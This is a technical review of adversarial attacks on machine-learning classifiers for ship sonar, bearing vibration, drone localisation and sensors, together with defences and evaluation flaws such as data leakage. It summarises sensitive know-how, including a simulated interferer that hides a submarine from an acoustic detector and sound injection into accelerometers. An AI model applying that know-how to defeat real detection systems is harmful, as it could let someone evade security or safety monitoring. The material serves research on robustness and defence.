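A spectrogram is consistent if it is the spectrogram of some signal, and inconsistent otherwise. *Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio* (Marafioti, Holighaus and Majdak, 2021) also uses these terms for spectrograms that keep only the magnitude of each value.

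Inconsistent spectrograms are easy to create because neighbouring windows overlap. Suppose a program cuts a signal of 16,000 samples per second into windows of 400 samples (25 milliseconds) and starts a new window every 160 samples. Each window shares 240 samples with the next, so the two cannot change independently. The Fourier transform of a window contains 400 independent numbers, but each new window adds only 160 samples. A five-second segment of 80,000 samples becomes about 200,000 numbers, and the spectrograms of real sounds fill only an 80,000-dimensional part of that space. *Consistent ICA* (2020) gives the general form of this count. An edit in a random direction would keep, on average, about 40 per cent of its energy after a program turned it into sound and computed the spectrogram again.

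Wisdom, Hershey and colleagues (2018) illustrated the effect with noisy speech in *Differentiable Consistency Constraints for Improved Deep Speech Enhancement*. They edited the speech's spectrogram to suppress the noise, converted the result to sound and computed the spectrogram of that sound, which differed substantially from the edited one. In their example, the conversion happened to bring the result closer to the clean speech. An attacker should instead expect the conversion to weaken the perturbation by discarding any part that no sound can carry.

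Ship classifiers usually take mel-spectrograms as input. With 128 bands for every 160 new samples, a mel-spectrogram has fewer values than the audio has samples, so counting alone does not rule out a sound that would produce an altered one. The close spacing of the low bands is a greater obstacle. If 128 bands span 0 to 8,000 hertz, the lowest are only about 14 hertz apart, but a 25-millisecond window cannot separate tones less than about 40 hertz apart. Neighbouring low bands, which hold most of a ship's machinery tones, therefore rise and fall together in any real sound. FGSM can raise one band and lower the next, and no sound would produce the result.

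A mel-spectrogram also omits phase, the point each frequency has reached in its cycle. A program that converts one back to sound has to estimate the phase, usually with the Griffin-Lim algorithm. The algorithm guesses the phase, converts the spectrogram to sound, and computes a new spectrogram from that sound. It then keeps the new phase, restores the target magnitudes and repeats. In *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of speech recognition, rebuilding the sound this way changed its mel features so much that the researchers used it as a defence against attacks.

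Perturbations to a spectrogram can still survive conversion to sound if the attacker has the original phase. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues, 2019) applied FGSM to ordinary spectrograms of music in ten genres and rebuilt the sound with the phase of the original recordings. This reduced the accuracy of a network that took the waveform as input, and that the attack had not used, from 78.0 to 27.9 per cent. Rebuilding the sound without an attack did not reduce accuracy.

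The perturbations were fairly strong, with an SNR of about 15 decibels, and all four listeners in a small test noticed them. The experiment did not test ordinary noise of the same strength, so noise alone might account for part of the drop in performance. Koerich and colleagues left out mel-spectrograms because even unaltered music was very noisy after reconstruction, with an SNR under 9 decibels. An intruder who edits a file has the original phase, but someone using a loudspeaker would have to know the phase before the ship's sound arrived.

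### An attack computed through the wave equation

An attacker can avoid inconsistent spectrograms by computing the emitted sound directly, with gradients that run back through the water as well as through the spectrogram calculation. Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, did this for an imagined submarine trying to pass an acoustic detector. The submarine emits a signal g(t) at position x_s, a separate interferer emits f(t) at x_i, and the detector at x_d classifies the spectrogram of what it receives. They search for the f that makes the loss L as large as possible:

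maximise L(Φ(ŝ), y)

subject to

∂²u/∂t² = c²∇²u + f(t) δ(x − x_i) + g(t) δ(x − x_s)

s(t) = u(x_d, t)

ŝ = 10 log₁₀ |STFT(s)|²

Here Φ is the network, and y is 1 if the submarine is present and 0 otherwise. The second line is the wave equation. The pressure u at any point is pulled towards the average of its surroundings, which makes disturbances travel at the speed of sound, c. The terms with δ confine the two sources to small spots. The third line takes the pressure at the detector, and the fourth turns it into a spectrogram in decibels, where STFT is the Fourier transform over successive short windows. A further condition limits f to a frequency band that a real loudspeaker could emit.

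Solving the wave equation takes several seconds, and the search needs dozens of evaluations for each perturbation. Because the equation is linear, the received signal is the sum of what each source would produce alone. Bassett and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the detector once to find how strongly each emitted sample affects each received sample, and reused the result. Each evaluation then took a tenth of a second or less instead of almost seven seconds, and they computed about 2,400 interfering signals in a few hours.

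#### The simulated water and the classifiers

The simulated region was a flat square, 100 metres on each side, in which sound travelled at 1,525 metres per second. It had no seabed or surface, and sound left through its edges without an echo. The submarine, interferer and detector all stayed still. The published coordinates place the submarine about 78 metres from the detector, with the interferer directly between them, about 8 metres from the submarine.

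The team attacked VGG-19, Inception V3 and GoogLeNet, three image networks pretrained on photographs, after retraining their final layers on simulated spectrograms. Each simulated source emitted one steady tone at a multiple of 10 hertz, up to 800 hertz. The networks had to label tones up to 400 hertz as the submarine and higher ones as harmless. The team added random noise to each received signal, in proportion to the signal's strength in each frequency band.

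Without the interferer, Inception V3 classified 97.75 per cent of 800 validation spectrograms correctly, GoogLeNet 97.5 per cent and VGG-19 95.9 per cent. With it, Inception V3 and GoogLeNet classified none correctly and VGG-19 classified one. In one example, the interferer's signal had about a tenth of the amplitude of the submarine's 260-hertz tone, and Inception V3's confidence that the submarine was present fell from 99.0 to 0.01 per cent. GoogLeNet failed in the same way on a 70-hertz tone when the interfering signal was nearly 20 times weaker than the submarine's.

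#### What the simulation leaves out

Bassett and colleagues simulated the source, the propagation, the noise and the detector, and measured nothing in water. Their experiment shows that an attacker does not need to edit the classifier's input directly. It is weaker evidence about attacks at sea, because they simulated still, uniform water without boundaries, which does little more than delay and weaken the sound. The interferer could therefore deliver almost any waveform it needed.

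The attacker also had information that no real attacker could have. The program computed a separate interfering signal for each spectrogram using the submarine's tone and the random noise, but at sea the interferer would have to transmit before that noise occurred. Bassett and colleagues suggested looking for perturbations that work whatever the background noise, but did not test any.

Two choices in the simulation probably made the attack easier or its physics less accurate. The noise followed the submarine's spectrum, so frequencies far from its tone were nearly silent, and adding even a very weak sound there causes a large change in decibels. Real ambient noise fills those bands whether or not a submarine is present. The calculation also modelled the water with 11,836 points, which works out to a spacing of about one metre. A wave at 1,000 hertz is 1.5 metres long, so the grid cannot represent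 it accurately, although the spectrogram extends to 3,000 hertz. Bassett and colleagues describe the grid as fairly coarse and the experiments as a proof of concept.

### What the sea does to a transmitted sound

In shallow water a sound reaches the hydrophone by several routes: directly, by reflection from the surface or the seabed, and by combinations of these. Li, Chitre and colleagues (2026), in *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library*, describe the received signal as

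r(t) = Σ h_p(t) × s(t − τ_p(t)) + n(t)

where s is the transmitted signal, h_p the strength of route p, τ_p its delay and n the ambient noise. The strengths and delays change with time. The researchers estimated them from recordings at eight sites, with ranges from 60 metres to 3,250 kilometres, and published the results with software that passes any chosen signal through a recorded channel. They warn that simulations with oversimplified channels have added more misunderstanding than progress to underwater communication. Bassett's water has one route, a constant delay and no motion, so the warning applies to it too.

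**Delay** matters because much of a perturbation's effect depends on its timing relative to the ship's sound. An attacker can raise the energy in a band by adding sound, but to lower it, the added sound has to arrive in the opposite phase and cancel part of the existing sound. Lowering a steady 1,000-hertz tone by 0.6 decibels takes an opposing tone with about 7 per cent of its amplitude. If the opposing tone arrives a quarter of a cycle late, which at 1,000 hertz corresponds to 38 centimetres of travel, it has almost no effect. If it arrives half a cycle late, it raises the level. Propeller hiss is even harder to cancel because it is random and nobody can predict its waveform. Adding an unrelated sound can only increase the energy on average, so an attacker who does not know the waveform cannot make the reductions, which are half of the changes that FGSM makes.

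Sound that reaches the sensor by several routes arrives with a different balance of frequencies. In the library's recordings off Rhode Island, in water about 100 metres deep, the strong arrivals spread over about 7 milliseconds and the weaker ones over about 17 milliseconds. Two equally strong arrivals 7 milliseconds apart reinforce each other at some frequencies and cancel at others, in a pattern that repeats every 143 hertz. A perturbation made of many carefully balanced frequencies would arrive with some missing and others too strong.

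Motion stretches or compresses the signal (the Doppler effect). In the same recordings, the transmitter moved at about 1.4 metres per second, which changes the delay by 0.93 milliseconds every second, almost a full cycle at 1,000 hertz. A perturbation aligned with a ship's steady 1,000-hertz tone at the start of a five-second segment would drift in and out of alignment nearly five times before the end. The attacker could correct for a known speed, but small variations in individual routes would remain.

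Absorption is a minor problem at the frequencies ship classifiers use most. Bassett and colleagues note that higher frequencies weaken more, and the usual textbook formula gives losses of about 0.07 decibels per kilometre at 1,000 hertz and 1.2 at 10,000. Over short distances, spreading weakens sound much more than absorption does. Ambient noise sets the minimum useful strength of a perturbation. This noise varies from site to site, and the library's noise models include sudden impulses as well as steady background.

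Recordings of ships cannot replace this kind of test. *UA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of audio models on underwater sounds, explains that a sea recording combines the source with the effects of its path, so researchers cannot change one and keep the other. The benchmark instead passes synthetic sources through BELLHOP, a program that calculates sound paths from the water's properties and boundaries. An attack study could do the same, or use the measured channels. However, five of the library's eight channels lie above 9,000 hertz, and the classifiers in Feng's experiment received nothing above 8,000 hertz. A survey, *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026), lists the difficulty of generating representative attacks on underwater acoustic signals as an obstacle to adversarial training.

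Speech researchers have a partial solution to the problem of uncertain paths. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) used perturbations to stop automatic systems from transcribing people's speech, and these had to work after travelling through a room. At each step in computing a perturbation, the program passed the altered speech through measured room responses, which record how a room delays, weakens and echoes a short click. It used 615 of these responses so that the perturbation did not depend on a single room. The same method could use measured underwater channels, but it gives up the precise alignment that makes white-box perturbations so efficient, so the attacker would probably need a stronger sound.

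### What happens when the attacker misjudges the path

Nobody appears to have published a test of how much an underwater attacker can misjudge the path to the sensor and still succeed. The closest evidence comes from radio. In *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*, Sinha and Soysal simulated an attack on a network that recognises how a radio signal encodes its data. The attacker knew the network's weights and transmitted a perturbation from a distance, after altering it to undo the expected effects of the path.

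An attacker who knew the exact state of the path at every moment could fool the classifier at any distance, given enough power. To make the perturbation arrive as strong as the receiver's noise, the attacker needed a transmission power of 4 decibels at a distance of 10 units and 30 decibels at 100 units. In a more realistic case, the attacker knew only the statistical behaviour of the fading, had to guess how quickly the signal weakened with distance, and transmitted at 4 decibels whatever the distance. At 100 units this was 26 decibels too weak, a factor of about 400 in power, and the attack failed. At 4 units it was 11 decibels stronger than necessary, which still fooled the classifier but made the attack easier to detect. Sinha and Soysal conclude that such attacks are likely to fail without a precise estimate of distance.

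The dependence on distance should carry over to water, since sound also weakens as it spreads, but the figures should not, because the simulated radio path weakened signals at a different rate. The radio model also scaled each sample separately and left out the echoes that, in the sea, spill from one sample into later ones. An earlier radio study, *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019), similarly found that attacks can work over the air but that effects in the receiver can weaken them significantly.

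Radio research suggests that an attacker may not need to know the incoming signal. Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, trained a network to generate universal perturbations, which work on signals the attacker has not seen. These reduced a radio classifier's accuracy from 69 to 23 per cent even when the defender tried to estimate the perturbation and subtract it. Against the same defence, a single fixed perturbation from earlier work reduced accuracy only to 67 per cent. If universal perturbations exist for ship classifiers, the attacker would not need to predict the ship's waveform, but the attack would still depend on the path to the sensor.

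### A loudspeaker against a drone's hearing

Some experimental drones find their position in a room by listening to their own rotors. Echoes from the walls change what the drone's microphones pick up, and a neural network estimates the position from those changes. In *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization*, Shor, Baskin and Bronstein (2026) combined a universal perturbation with a model of how sound travels to attack such a network from one simulated loudspeaker in the room.

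The attack used the same repeating sound wherever the drone was. The sound was made of tones between 50 and 2,000 hertz whose frequencies fitted the rotors' cycle, so that the drone could not recognise it by its rhythm. PGD, with full access to the network, adjusted the strengths of the tones. The experiments used models of real rooms to simulate how the sound would reach each microphone, and did not play it to a drone through a loudspeaker.

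On a scale where each room runs from 0 to 1, Shor and colleagues report that the strongest attack raised the error from 4.87 to 37.4 per cent. Always reporting the centre of a square room would give an error of 29 or 41 per cent, depending on whether the calculation treats the two coordinates separately or as one distance, so the attack left the network little better than a guess. The strongest attacks were not faint, because the limits allowed up to half of the drone signal's average amplitude and power. Moving the loudspeaker to a better position hardly helped. White noise reduced the strongest attack's effect only slightly, and it made the drone less accurate when there was no attack. Targeted attacks worked almost everywhere in the room for some chosen positions and failed for others.

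#### Recovering the interfering sound

The defence relies on the drone's control of its own sound. If all the rotors shift their angle by an amount equivalent to j samples, the drone's sound moves by j samples, while the loudspeaker's sound stays where it was. Write s(t; j) for the value a microphone records at time t with a shift of j, and σ(t) for the interfering sound there. At time j, the shifted drone sound has the value that the unshifted sound had at time 0, so it drops out of the difference:

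s(j; j) − s(0; 0) = σ(j) − σ(0)

Repeating the measurement for every j recovers the whole interfering waveform, except for the constant σ(0), which the researchers set to zero. The drone then subtracts the waveform from its recording. Even under the strongest attack, the error fell to about 5.7 per cent, close to the 4.87 per cent without an attack.

The method takes several seconds to recover one waveform and assumes that the interfering sound repeats exactly during that time. The drone must also stay in roughly the same place, because moving would change how the sound reaches its microphones. Shor and colleagues argue that an attacker could not react quickly enough to the rotor shifts to defeat the defence, but a loudspeaker that changed its sound from one cycle to the next would break the subtraction without reacting to the shifts. The study did not test this. The defence also has no direct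 equivalent in passive sonar, where the listener does not control the ship's sound.

### Sound that moves the sensor

Sound can disturb the sensing element of a vibration sensor. A MEMS accelerometer, a motion sensor built on a chip, contains a tiny mass on springs. Acceleration displaces the mass, and the chip measures the displacement electrically. Sound also shakes the mass, and near the natural frequency of the mass and springs, even a moderate sound can cause a large displacement.

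Filters in the chip should remove such a fast oscillation, but they can fail in two ways. An overloaded amplifier may cut off one side of the oscillation more than the other, which shifts the average and makes a stationary sensor report a steady acceleration. If the oscillation reaches the part of the chip that takes samples, it can appear as a much slower one. For example, a 5,001-hertz tone sampled 1,000 times a second gives the same samples as a 1-hertz tone.

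In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel and colleagues tested whether sound could alter the readings of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. It could bias the readings of 75 per cent of the models and give fuller control of the output in 65 per cent. In one demonstration, a fitness tracker counted steps that nobody had taken. Tu and colleagues extended the work in *Injected and Delivered* (2018) to gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and to devices whose sampling rate drifts.

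These experiments show that sound can falsify a reading, but they did not attack a fault diagnosis model. The false signals were mostly slow, like a tilt or a step. A bearing classifier uses vibration at thousands of hertz, and an FGSM perturbation needs a chosen sign at each of its 2,048 samples. A resonance responds strongly only in a narrow range of frequencies, so sound at that resonance could not reproduce such a waveform. It could still make a classifier err by overwhelming or shifting the signal, but that might trigger an alarm on the overall vibration level. Many industrial vibration sensors use a piezoelectric crystal instead of a MEMS chip, so the *WALNUT* results do not apply to them directly.

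Sound can also pass through water and the wall of a sealed vessel and disturb the mechanical parts inside. *Active Localization of Close-range Adversarial Acoustic Sources for Underwater Data Center Surveillance* (Abdullah, Blow and colleagues, 2025) examines this threat to data centres in pressure vessels on or below the sea surface, where sound at a frequency that makes the structure resonate can disturb the moving heads of hard drives. According to the team, a sustained attack can cause total failure within about 85 seconds. The attack uses a narrow band of frequencies to stop the equipment from working, so it does not need the precise waveform of an adversarial example.

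A defender can use the sound to find its source. Abdullah and colleagues placed one hydrophone on the structure and another on a moving robot, and compared the sound's arrival time and frequency at the two. Their calculation corrects for reflections from the surface and the seabed, which would also distort an attacker's perturbation. In simulations and open-water trials, the method located the source to within a metre, and it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in most scenarios.

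## Why vibration and underwater signals differ in vulnerability

Ship classifiers have so far failed under much fainter perturbations than bearing classifiers have. Feng and colleagues fooled a ship classifier by changing each spectrogram cell by a few hundredths of a standard deviation. The perturbations that Chen and Yan added to bearing signals had, by a reasonable estimate, about as much energy as the vibration itself. The physics of the two signals may explain part of this gap, but much of it could come from how each team scaled its inputs, chose its perturbation budgets and split its recordings. No published experiment seems to separate these causes.

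### What should replace "imperceptible"

Lee and colleagues found that the average waveforms of four bearing states were indistinguishable when plotted, although their average spectra differed clearly. People do not diagnose bearings by looking at raw waveforms, so the lack of a visible change in the waveform is very weak evidence that a perturbation would go unnoticed.

For ship signals, "imperceptible" still has some meaning because sonar analysts examine LOFAR and DEMON displays. The relevant test would be whether a trained analyst notices the perturbation on those displays. Feng and colleagues instead compared mel-spectrograms by eye, and no published attack on a ship classifier appears to include a trial with analysts.

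Chen and Yan proposed energy as a replacement. They listed four ways a disturbance can enter a vibration signal: moving machinery, the system's own circuits, a virus that rewrites the data, and an external force on the sensor. Energy measures the attacker's effort only in the last case, since a virus can write a large number as easily as a small one. But for any attack, energy determines the risk of setting off an alarm on the overall level. A perturbation unrelated to the signal raises that level by 0.5 per cent at an SNR of 20 decibels, by 5 per cent at 10 and by 41 per cent at 0. An alarm set to a rise of 25 per cent would not go off if the SNR were above about 2.5 decibels, so it would limit the attacker only loosely.

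Checking frequency bands separately is stricter. Suppose a tenth of the spectrum holds 99 per cent of a signal's energy, and a perturbation 20 decibels below the signal is spread evenly over all frequencies. The other nine tenths hold 1 per cent of the signal's energy, and the perturbation adds energy equal to another 0.9 per cent of the signal's total, so the energy there nearly doubles.

In a process plant, the readings also have to agree with one another. Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* that industrial records can mix continuous readings with discrete states and timestamps, usually under rules of internal consistency, and that a control system would discard a clearly corrupt sample. A perturbation that is tiny in every channel can still break the consistency rules,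 for example by lowering a flow reading while the pump speed and tank level stay the same.

### Where the class information lies

A damaged bearing produces short bursts of ringing at a regular rate, with 17 or 18 bursts in one of Chen and Yan's windows. A ship produces steady tones over a broadband hiss. The repetition should protect a bearing diagnosis because an attacker would have to disguise every burst, while a tone should be easier to forge. If a frequency band holds a thousandth of a ship's sound energy, adding a false tone at an SNR of 30 decibels doubles the energy in that band.

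Chen and Yan suggested that motor signals may be easier to attack than speech. They argued that neighbouring samples of speech depend closely on one another, which restricts an attacker, while motor signals can change abruptly. However, they did not attack speech for comparison, and neighbouring samples of a ringing resonance also depend closely on one another.

These arguments matter only if the networks use the physical signature, and many bearing networks may not. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues tested WDCNN on bearings that were not in its training data. They measured AUROC, the probability that a signal with a given fault gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 50 per cent. On recordings from Paderborn University in Germany, WDCNN scored 54 per cent with the raw waveform, so it had learned almost nothing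 that carried over to a new bearing. It scored 77 per cent with the envelope spectrum, which measures how often the ringing swells and so shows the knock rate directly. On the CWRU data the envelope spectrum made little difference (64 against 63 per cent), perhaps because each network in that experiment trained on only three recordings.

Chen and Yan, Lee and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all gave their networks raw waveforms. Their attacks may therefore have exploited something other than the knocks. If so, the redundancy of the knocks offered no protection.

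Soti and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a small convolutional network trained on DeepShip. The frequencies that supported a correct answer were very low for passenger ships, low to middle for tugs and spread over a broad range for tankers, which is roughly what machinery tones would produce. But *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* notes that shipping noise dominates the range from 10 to 1,000 hertz near commercial routes, so a network that relies on low frequencies could be using the site's background noise as well as the ship's sound.

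### Noise at sea and steady test rigs

Noise could make a classifier more or less robust. Training on recordings from many conditions may make a network less sensitive to small changes, but noise that blurs the classes may leave many inputs close to a decision boundary, where a small perturbation can change the predicted class.

Recording conditions change how a ship sounds. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition*, compared ShipsEar recordings of one passenger ship, the *Minho Uno*. Winds of 10.5 and 13 kilometres per hour added vertical stripes to the spectrogram, and greater range and depth weakened the high frequencies. (The "adversarial" in the title refers to a training method that discourages the network from using cues about wind, depth or range, not to an attack.) But ShipsEar covers fairly mild conditions. In 65 of its 90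 recordings the ship was within 50 metres of the hydrophone, only one recording was made from beyond 200 metres, and the windiest group only goes up to 18 kilometres per hour.

Hashemi and colleagues used 122,878 held-out segments from ships within two kilometres to train a second model that predicted, from the ship's details alone, whether their classifier had labelled each segment correctly. A ship's identity and physical characteristics predicted the errors far better than its distance did.

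The attack results also don't isolate the effect of noise. Feng and colleagues reported a drop of about 70 percentage points under the stronger PGD attacks on both ShipsEar and the harder DeepShip. Lee and colleagues tested two bearing rigs with the same networks, window length and attack budget, which allows a rough comparison. Transferred, targeted PGD examples left an average F1 score of 0.74 on the DU rig, where vibration from neighbouring bearings mixes into the signal, compared with 0.90 on CWRU. However, their untargeted TIM attack showed the opposite pattern, and the rigs also differ in speed, bearings and sampling rate.

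Sea noise may still protect a hydrophone against an attack played through a loudspeaker, because it can mask the attacker's sound. In a digital attack, the attacker directly alters a recording that already contains the noise, so the noise does not mask the perturbation.

### Input form, length and scale

The number of inputs varies widely between studies. Chen and Yan's bearing windows have 2,048 samples, Feng and colleagues' ship spectrograms have 65,536 cells, and the process windows of Perales Gómez and colleagues have 260 readings (52 variables at five time steps). If vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs, as theory suggests for networks at the start of training, input size alone should make a ship spectrogram 5.7 times as vulnerable as a bearing window, a difference of 15 decibels.

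Input length cannot fully explain the difference in vulnerability, because Feng and colleagues' four networks all had inputs of the same size. With perturbation budgets matched for input scaling, PGD left the UATR-Transformer with 8 per cent accuracy and ResNet18 with 54 per cent. A bearing study and a ship study could easily differ by as much because they used different networks.

Scaling can also make the same budget larger, relative to the signal, for some classes than for others. Lee and colleagues scaled each window by its own lowest and highest samples, so their budget of 0.1 gives an SNR of about 9 decibels in a noise-like healthy window. In a faulty window with sharp knocks, the peak might be eight times the standard deviation, and the same budget would give about 2 decibels. In that case, an attacker hiding a fault could use a perturbation about 7 decibels larger, relative to the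 signal, than one raising a false alarm. Ship studies that standardise a whole dataset together do not have this asymmetry, although a quiet recording still gets a relatively larger perturbation than a loud one.

### Whether the fault survives the attack

An adversarial example counts as an error only if the original label is still right. Perales Gómez and colleagues illustrate this with a cyberattack that cuts off a district's water by closing a valve, which the data records as 0 for closed and 1 for open. An intruder alters the record to get past an anomaly detector, and the alteration grows until the recorded value reaches 1. The detector then correctly reports normal operation, because the water is flowing again, but an ordinary robustness test would count this as a successful attack.

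Their method uses extra classifiers, called support models, to remove such cases:

1. Train the detector under test, and train support models of a different kind on the same data to separate normal from anomalous samples.
2. Attack the detector so that anomalous samples come out as normal.
3. Discard an altered sample if a majority of the support models also call it normal.
4. Measure the perturbation in the samples that remain.

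The measure is empirical robustness (ER), the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the original sample, averaged over N samples:

ER = (1/N) × Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ / ‖xᵢ‖

A higher value means that the attacker needed a larger perturbation. For a single sample the SNR in decibels is −20 log₁₀(ER).

The team tested this on Tennessee Eastman data with two detectors, an LSTM, which reads the time steps in sequence, and a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D-CNN). The support models were a random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. The white-box attack took up to 100 steps of 0.005 standard deviations and stopped altering each sample once the detector classified it as normal. The support models rejected about 10 per cent of the successful examples against the LSTM and 15 per cent of those against the 1D-CNN. Among the examples they accepted, the median ER was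 0.601 for the LSTM and 1.110 for the 1D-CNN, or about 4.4 and −0.9 decibels. The team concluded that the 1D-CNN is markedly more robust.

The ratios need careful interpretation because the data are standardised, so a sample's length is its distance from the average state of the plant. An attacker who replaced every reading with the average would get a ratio of exactly 1. The typical example against the 1D-CNN had a higher ratio, meaning that it changed the sample by more than removing the anomaly altogether would have. Yet no reading could move by more than half a standard deviation (100 × 0.005). This is possible only if the typical anomalous sample lay within about 0.45 standard deviations of the average, which could happen if a few extreme anomalies inflated the standard deviations.

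The filter is also weaker than the models it checks. The random forest had an F1 score of 0.844 and XGBoost 0.781, against 0.929 for the LSTM and 0.976 for the 1D-CNN, although the detectors had the harder task of naming the type of anomaly. The filter removes a sample from the test only when both support models classify it as normal, and they may agree only because the perturbation happened to transfer to them. Perales Gómez and colleagues chose tree-based models to make that less likely, but they acknowledge that other support models could give different results.

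Comparing the two detectors by ER has another weakness, because the ER covers only successful attacks. Out of 4,000,000 anomalous samples, the attack succeeded on 75 per cent against the 1D-CNN and 66 per cent against the LSTM, so the ER leaves out more samples for the LSTM. By success rate, the LSTM was the more robust of the two.

How far the problem extends to other sensors depends on what the altered value does. Altering a command to a valve changes the plant and can remove the danger, whereas altering a vibration reading leaves a cracked bearing cracked. For vibration readings, it matters whether the altered signal still contains evidence of the crack. If it does not, no classifier could have given the right answer, and the attack amounts to replacing the data.

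By this standard, the ship attacks are cleaner than some of the bearing attacks. If the spectrogram values have a standard deviation of 10 decibels, Feng and colleagues' largest budget moves each cell by at most 0.6 decibels. A machinery tone that stood 10 decibels above its surroundings would still stand at least 8.8 decibels above them. Chen and Yan's PGD perturbation probably had more energy than the vibration and could have buried the ringing. Chen and Yan do not report checking the envelope spectrum of the altered windows for the knock rate, which would show whether it did.

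### Near-perfect scores and what they do to robustness

#### Bearings

Many bearing studies report almost perfect accuracy because they test networks on bearings already used in training. Vieira and colleagues call this data leakage. They cite one review that found flawed designs in 40 of 41 studies of the CWRU data, and another that found rigorous data splits in only 6 of 55 bearing papers from 2020 to 2024. Of the 18 papers from 2025 that they examined, eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, such as motor load, and one did not explain its method. Seventeen of the 18 reported results of 97 per cent or better.

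Accuracy may fall after a stricter split only because the network had fewer bearings to learn from. To rule this out, Vieira and colleagues kept each trained network fixed and changed only the test data. They sorted the CWRU recordings of faulty bearings into twelve groups by pit size and motor load, each containing one inner-race, one outer-race and one ball fault, and trained WDCNN on one group at a time. It scored an AUROC of 100 per cent on the same bearings at other loads, but 63 per cent on other bearings.

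Part of that drop may be due to pit size. In the CWRU data, different bearings with the same type of fault also have different pit sizes, so the stricter test uses pits of a size the network was not trained on. Pit size is less likely to explain the Paderborn drop, which was larger, from 99 to 54 per cent. Vieira and colleagues found that the most influential internal features of a CWRU network were similar across recordings of one bearing but took inconsistent values for other bearings with the same fault.

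Leakage is even worse for the healthy class. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* points out that the data contain only one healthy configuration, so any train-test split of its recordings leaks. Every CWRU experiment that disguises a fault as "normal" therefore targets a bearing that the network was trained on.

#### Ships

A network trained on ShipsEar may memorise the recordings more than the ships. Feng and colleagues randomly split the data with about 16 segments per recording, so almost every test segment had neighbours from the same recording in the training set.

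*Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) measured how much recording conditions help a network trained to recognise individual vessels across separate passages. When the researchers mixed ShipsEar with a second collection, IARA, the network seemed to match ShipsEar vessels well, with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC, on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.857. Removing the advantage of a shared site and recording equipment lowered the AUC by about 0.30, leaving a result close to guessing. The test had only 13 matching pairs, so these figures are rough.

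Splitting ShipsEar by recording does not fully solve the problem, because most of its repeat recordings of a vessel come from one docking, minutes apart, as the vessel enters, waits and leaves. The classes are also very small. *Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2024) published a split that puts each recording entirely in either the training or the test set, and its dredger class has four training recordings and one test recording. The paper also reports that almost no earlier studies had disclosed their splits.

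DeepShip has 609 recordings of 265 vessels, so a split by recording can put the same vessel in both the training and test sets. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) compared a random split of DeepShip recordings with a split by date. ResNet18 networks scored higher with the random split, whose test set contains fewer unfamiliar ships, but generalised less well to ShipsEar.

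Leakage can also change how networks rank. On Hashemi and colleagues' own dataset, it raised accuracy by amounts ranging from 8 percentage points for the one convolutional network to 21 for the Transformer ViT. Without leakage, Swin, another Transformer, replaced ViT as the most accurate network. Feng and colleagues' comparison of convolutional networks with Transformers uses a leaky split, so its results may partly reflect which designs memorise best.

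#### Fragile or falsely robust

Memorisation can raise or lower a robustness figure. Vieira and colleagues built an artificial example with 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Three features are about 1.5 higher in faulty bearings. Another 48 features each identify one bearing, with a value of 8 for that bearing and 0 for the rest. Every feature also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible rule based on the three fault features is right 90.3 per cent of the time, but a simple classifier scored higher when tested on bearings it had seen in training.

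The table compares three hand-made rules, using the same set-up, under an attack that changes every feature by up to ε. The last column gives the ε at which a typical answer changes.

| Rule | Familiar bearings | New bearings | ε needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the three fault features | 90% correct | 90% correct | 0.75 |
| Add the identity features of faulty bearings and subtract those of healthy ones | 88% correct | 50% correct | 0.17 |
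| Report a fault if the identity feature of any faulty bearing exceeds 4 | over 99.9% correct | 50% correct | 2 to 4 |

Both memorising rules are useless on a new bearing. One is more than four times as fragile as the rule that learned the fault itself, because 48 small changes add up. The other is several times as robust, because the attacker has to overcome a single large feature. A robustness figure from a leaky split could therefore understate or overstate the robustness of a model that has learned the fault. No published study appears to have run the same attack on a leaky split and a clean one for either kind of signal.

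Leakage affects both fields, so it does not by itself explain why ship classifiers seem weaker. It also makes robustness figures from both fields poor predictors of how a model would behave on a new machine or ship.

### The studies on one decibel scale

The table compares the main attacks by adjusted SNR, where a lower figure means a larger perturbation. For Chen and Yan, this figure excludes the constant offset in their signals. For Perales Gómez and colleagues, it is converted from their ER. For the other attacks, it is calculated from the perturbation budget and the estimated or stated scale of the input.

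| Attack | Published SNR | Adjusted SNR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Yan, bearings, WDCNN, PGD | 7.3 dB | about −5 dB | 99.9% success |
| Chen and Yan, bearings, WDCNN, FGSM | 17.2 dB | about 5 dB | 97.5% success |
| Lee and colleagues, bearings, transfer to a chosen state, ε = 0.1 | none | about 9 dB | average F1 score 0.78 |
| Later PGD attack on a small CWRU network, ε = 0.009 | none | about 22 dB | accuracy 91% to 2% at 1,797 rpm |
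| Perales Gómez and colleagues, chemical process, 1D-CNN | none | −0.9 dB | median successful attack |
| Perales Gómez and colleagues, chemical process, LSTM | none | 4.4 dB | median successful attack |
| Feng and colleagues, ships, ResNet18, PGD, ε = 0.06 | 16.3 dB | about 24 dB | accuracy 7% |
| Feng and colleagues, ships, UATR-Transformer, PGD, ε = 0.01 | 22.6 dB | about 34 dB | accuracy 8% |

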